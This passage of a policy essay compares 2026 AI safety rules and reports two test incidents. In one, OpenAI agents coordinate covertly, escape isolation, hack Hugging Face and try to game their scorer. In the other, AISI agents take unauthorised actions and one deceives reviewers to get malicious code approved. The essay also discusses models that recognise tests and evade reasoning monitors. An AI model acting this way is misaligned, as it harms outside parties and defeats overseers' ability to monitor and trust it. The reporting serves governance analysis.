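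The London statement calls for governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability, rather than repeating the general demand that developers show their systems to be safe. Models above the thresholds would undergo testing before deployment and, where warranted, a delay in release. A "legal compact" would make this binding, so the statement is firmer in that respect than the company commitments. For biology, it proposes graded oversight modelled on laboratory safety levels, with early access for the authorities so that developers do not make the important judgements alone.

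These measures could stop a dangerous release, but they don't specify who has to prove what. "Where warranted" suggests that someone must first find a reason for delay, which is close to the rule the scientists had rejected since 2023. If the tests were inconclusive, a developer could argue that no delay was warranted.

The change of subject may partly explain this. A model that can find software flaws helps people repair them as well as exploit them, so a developer cannot sensibly promise that it will never be useful to an attacker. Delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. The signatories therefore recommended giving "validated defenders" early access, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos that month. The statement does not specify who would validate them. Yao and Zhang, who both work at Dong's university, signed the statement, which endorses the kind of selective access that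 Dong would criticise in August.

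## Test incidents and new legal duties in 2026

The Shanghai signatories wanted developers to test their most capable systems before releasing them. In July 2026, during tests at OpenAI and at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, AI agents took actions on the open internet that nobody had asked for. The agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers.

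### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. From 10 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot".

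Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among them. Some agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part.

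The agents may have crossed the Beijing statement's red line on autonomous cyberattacks, but the signatories did not define how serious the harm has to be to count.

OpenAI ran these tests without many of the protections that its customers' systems have. In later experiments, running the models in the ordinary ChatGPT setup could make them more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may overstate what its monitoring in July could have done, because the company has since studied the incident and knows what to look for. One of its teams had noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance.

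Wijk and Cotra work at METR, the independent evaluator, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not assess OpenAI's planned remedies, so the public has an outside account of what the agents did but must rely mostly on OpenAI's assurance that the remedies will work. METR has since called for deeper investigations that also examine whether a developer's remedies address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

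### The 19 actions at the AI Security Institute

On 4 August AISI reported a smaller incident from its own cyber tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to get it approved. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

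The two Sol actions came from a single run, so nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, or about one in five. This is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by the intended route. Some agents with correct instructions misbehaved too, though.

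AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had previously been unclear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up an unusual data transfer. Staff then stopped the tests within about an hour.

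### Why a check at deployment comes too late

The model that mainly drove the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that "was not intended for release", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A duty to show safety before deployment would therefore not have applied to it, though the 2023 Ditchley Park wording would have, because it also covered training.

Extending the duty to training and testing creates a problem, because finding out whether a model is dangerous requires testing it, often with its safeguards off and in realistic conditions. A regulator that demands more evidence will therefore cause more risky tests. One solution is to require a narrower safety case for the test itself. The developer would have to show that the test environment could contain a dangerous model, but not yet that the model is harmless. AISI similarly concluded that good containment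 should hold even if a model probes its limits. It now intends to restrict internet access more finely, which may make the tests less realistic and therefore less informative.

OpenAI's response includes two internal rules that resemble the Shanghai demand because they stop work when safety is in doubt. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (a kind of training by reward) was still on hold in late August while the company gathered more evidence of alignment. When monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But OpenAI decides how much evidence is enough, and it can change either rule.

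### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The company disclosed in its safety report that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical review of that report, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that without a change of course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. This prediction goes beyond the evidence, because an increase in signs of recognition does not show what share of tests the model recognises.

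OpenAI had already conceded the general point about the earlier model in a September addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and OpenAI had made such monitoring a main part of its response to the July break-in.

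AISI's incident raises the opposite possibility, that an agent might mistake the real world for a test. The institute could not be certain when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that behaves badly because of this mistake needs a different remedy from one that behaves well because it thinks somebody is watching.

Tests remain useful for measuring properties that do not depend on a model's intentions. SecureBio, a biological-risk organisation, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October. With one layer of protection switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before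 the release. The outside evaluation improved the model before release, but SecureBio depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

### What the new rules require

A rule reverses the burden of proof if a developer with inconclusive evidence has to keep its model off the market. The table applies that test to the main rules of 2026.

| Rule | What a developer must show | To whom | When | Who verifies it | Does missing evidence block release? |
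|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | How it manages catastrophic risk, with summaries of its assessments | The public and the state | Before or at deployment | No compulsory audit | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | How it manages catastrophic risk | The public and the state | From January 2027; serious incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as in California, and that it complies with the framework rules | The public, the state and an auditor | Before or at deployment; audits yearly from 2028 | An independent auditor | No |
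| EU AI Act | That it evaluates its most powerful models and reduces their systemic risks | The European Commission | A continuing duty, with no approval stage | The Commission, which can run its own evaluations | Not automatically, but the Commission can restrict sales |
| US voluntary framework | Nothing, though it may offer access to a model | The federal government | Up to 30 days before release | The federal government | No |
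| US export controls | No known standard of safety | The Commerce Department | When the department intervenes | The Commerce Department | At the department's discretion |
| China, rules for public generative AI services | Mainly that outputs meet content and security rules | The internet regulator | Before public launch | The provider or a hired assessor, then the regulator | Yes, for public services |

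In California, a developer whose tests of a new model neither reveal a serious danger nor rule one out can publish an honest account of them and release the model the same day. SB 53 requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. The developer breaks the law if it publishes nothing or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, but not merely because its evidence is weak.

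Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they write. If a company's framework promises to hold back doubtful models, the state can enforce that promise. This is an advance on voluntary commitments, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is easier to comply with.

California and Illinois both require these frameworks to cover risks from internal use, so the requirements apply before deployment, when the July incidents took place. Developers can begin a dangerous test without either state approving their safeguards. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it could exclude a very capable model trained efficiently. The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

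Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California considered requiring third-party audits and a "kill switch", but SB 53 includes neither (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as part of a shift towards making companies show that their safety processes work as intended.

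The auditor examines whether a developer complies with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer could follow its framework, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model if the framework tolerates too much risk or relies on tests that the model can distinguish from real use. Because the audit is annual, a model may be on sale for months before anybody checks how its developer handled it. The audit could still deter careless work, and it would give Illinois officials evidence that they would struggle to collect themselves.

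The state penalties are small for the largest companies. California can impose up to $1 million per violation and Illinois up to $3 million. These maximums equal 0.01% and 0.03% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. The European Union's maximum for such a company is 3%, or $300 million.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. This puts part of the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer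 does not need the Commission's approval before release, so a model can be in use while the two sides argue about the evidence.

The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with risks from rogue AI. The July incidents may test that claim. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, over agents that had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think such incidents are covered by the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. If they are right, the EU has very little power over the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in happened, despite its strong powers over released models.

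A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their best models, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts this. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

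These interventions were stronger than anything in the state laws because they kept models from customers. But they did not impose the burden of proof that the Shanghai Consensus demanded of developers, because no published rule set out what a company had to show to release its model. Whether a developer had to wait might therefore not depend on the quality of its evidence.

China comes closest to reversing the burden of proof, though mostly for different risks. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a provider must show compliance and register before opening such a service to the public. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee sets measurable tests. For example, a model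 should refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it ought to refuse.

Much of this evidence concerns what a model says, including political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover an internal prototype like OpenAI's. The Chinese system shows that a large country can require providers to produce evidence before launch without stopping its AI industry. It is weaker evidence that the same approach would work for loss of control, for which nobody has a test as simple as counting refusals.

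### Calls for stronger proof, and Washington's position

AISI's report prompted a response from China within days. Dong opened her August article with the 19 actions and argued that developers should rigorously evaluate a model's most troubling capabilities before release. She wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to decide together what evidence a developer should need before deployment.

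She writes that verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", unlike a licence that a company obtains once. She does not refer to the Shanghai statement, and she does not say whether a model may go on sale when the evidence is inconclusive. Two governments could adopt all her tests and still disagree about such a model.

In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to bdnews24's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), a Reuters report, they wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. The signatories included Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who had all signed the Shanghai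 Consensus. The letter followed the year's incidents, and its main demands apply to testing, which a rule about deployment doesn't cover.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. The signatories also described the failures as irresponsible neglect of standard cybersecurity practice, which better isolation could prevent, according to CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026). They and LeCun disagree about what happens as models improve. Even if LeCun is right about existential risk, engineering failures are a good reason to make developers show that their test environments can contain the models, much as chemical plant operators have to show that their tanks can contain chemicals.

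The letter also argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord on safety measures with no formal means of enforcement. The administration had been blocking American laboratories from giving AISI early access to their models until two days before the letter appeared.

President Trump has since taken a position that leaves little room for the scientists' demand. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). It is hard to read this as opposition to all government control over releases, given the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. But the administration has not accepted a general rule that would bind both it and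 the companies by fixing in advance what evidence a developer must provide and what happens if that evidence falls short.
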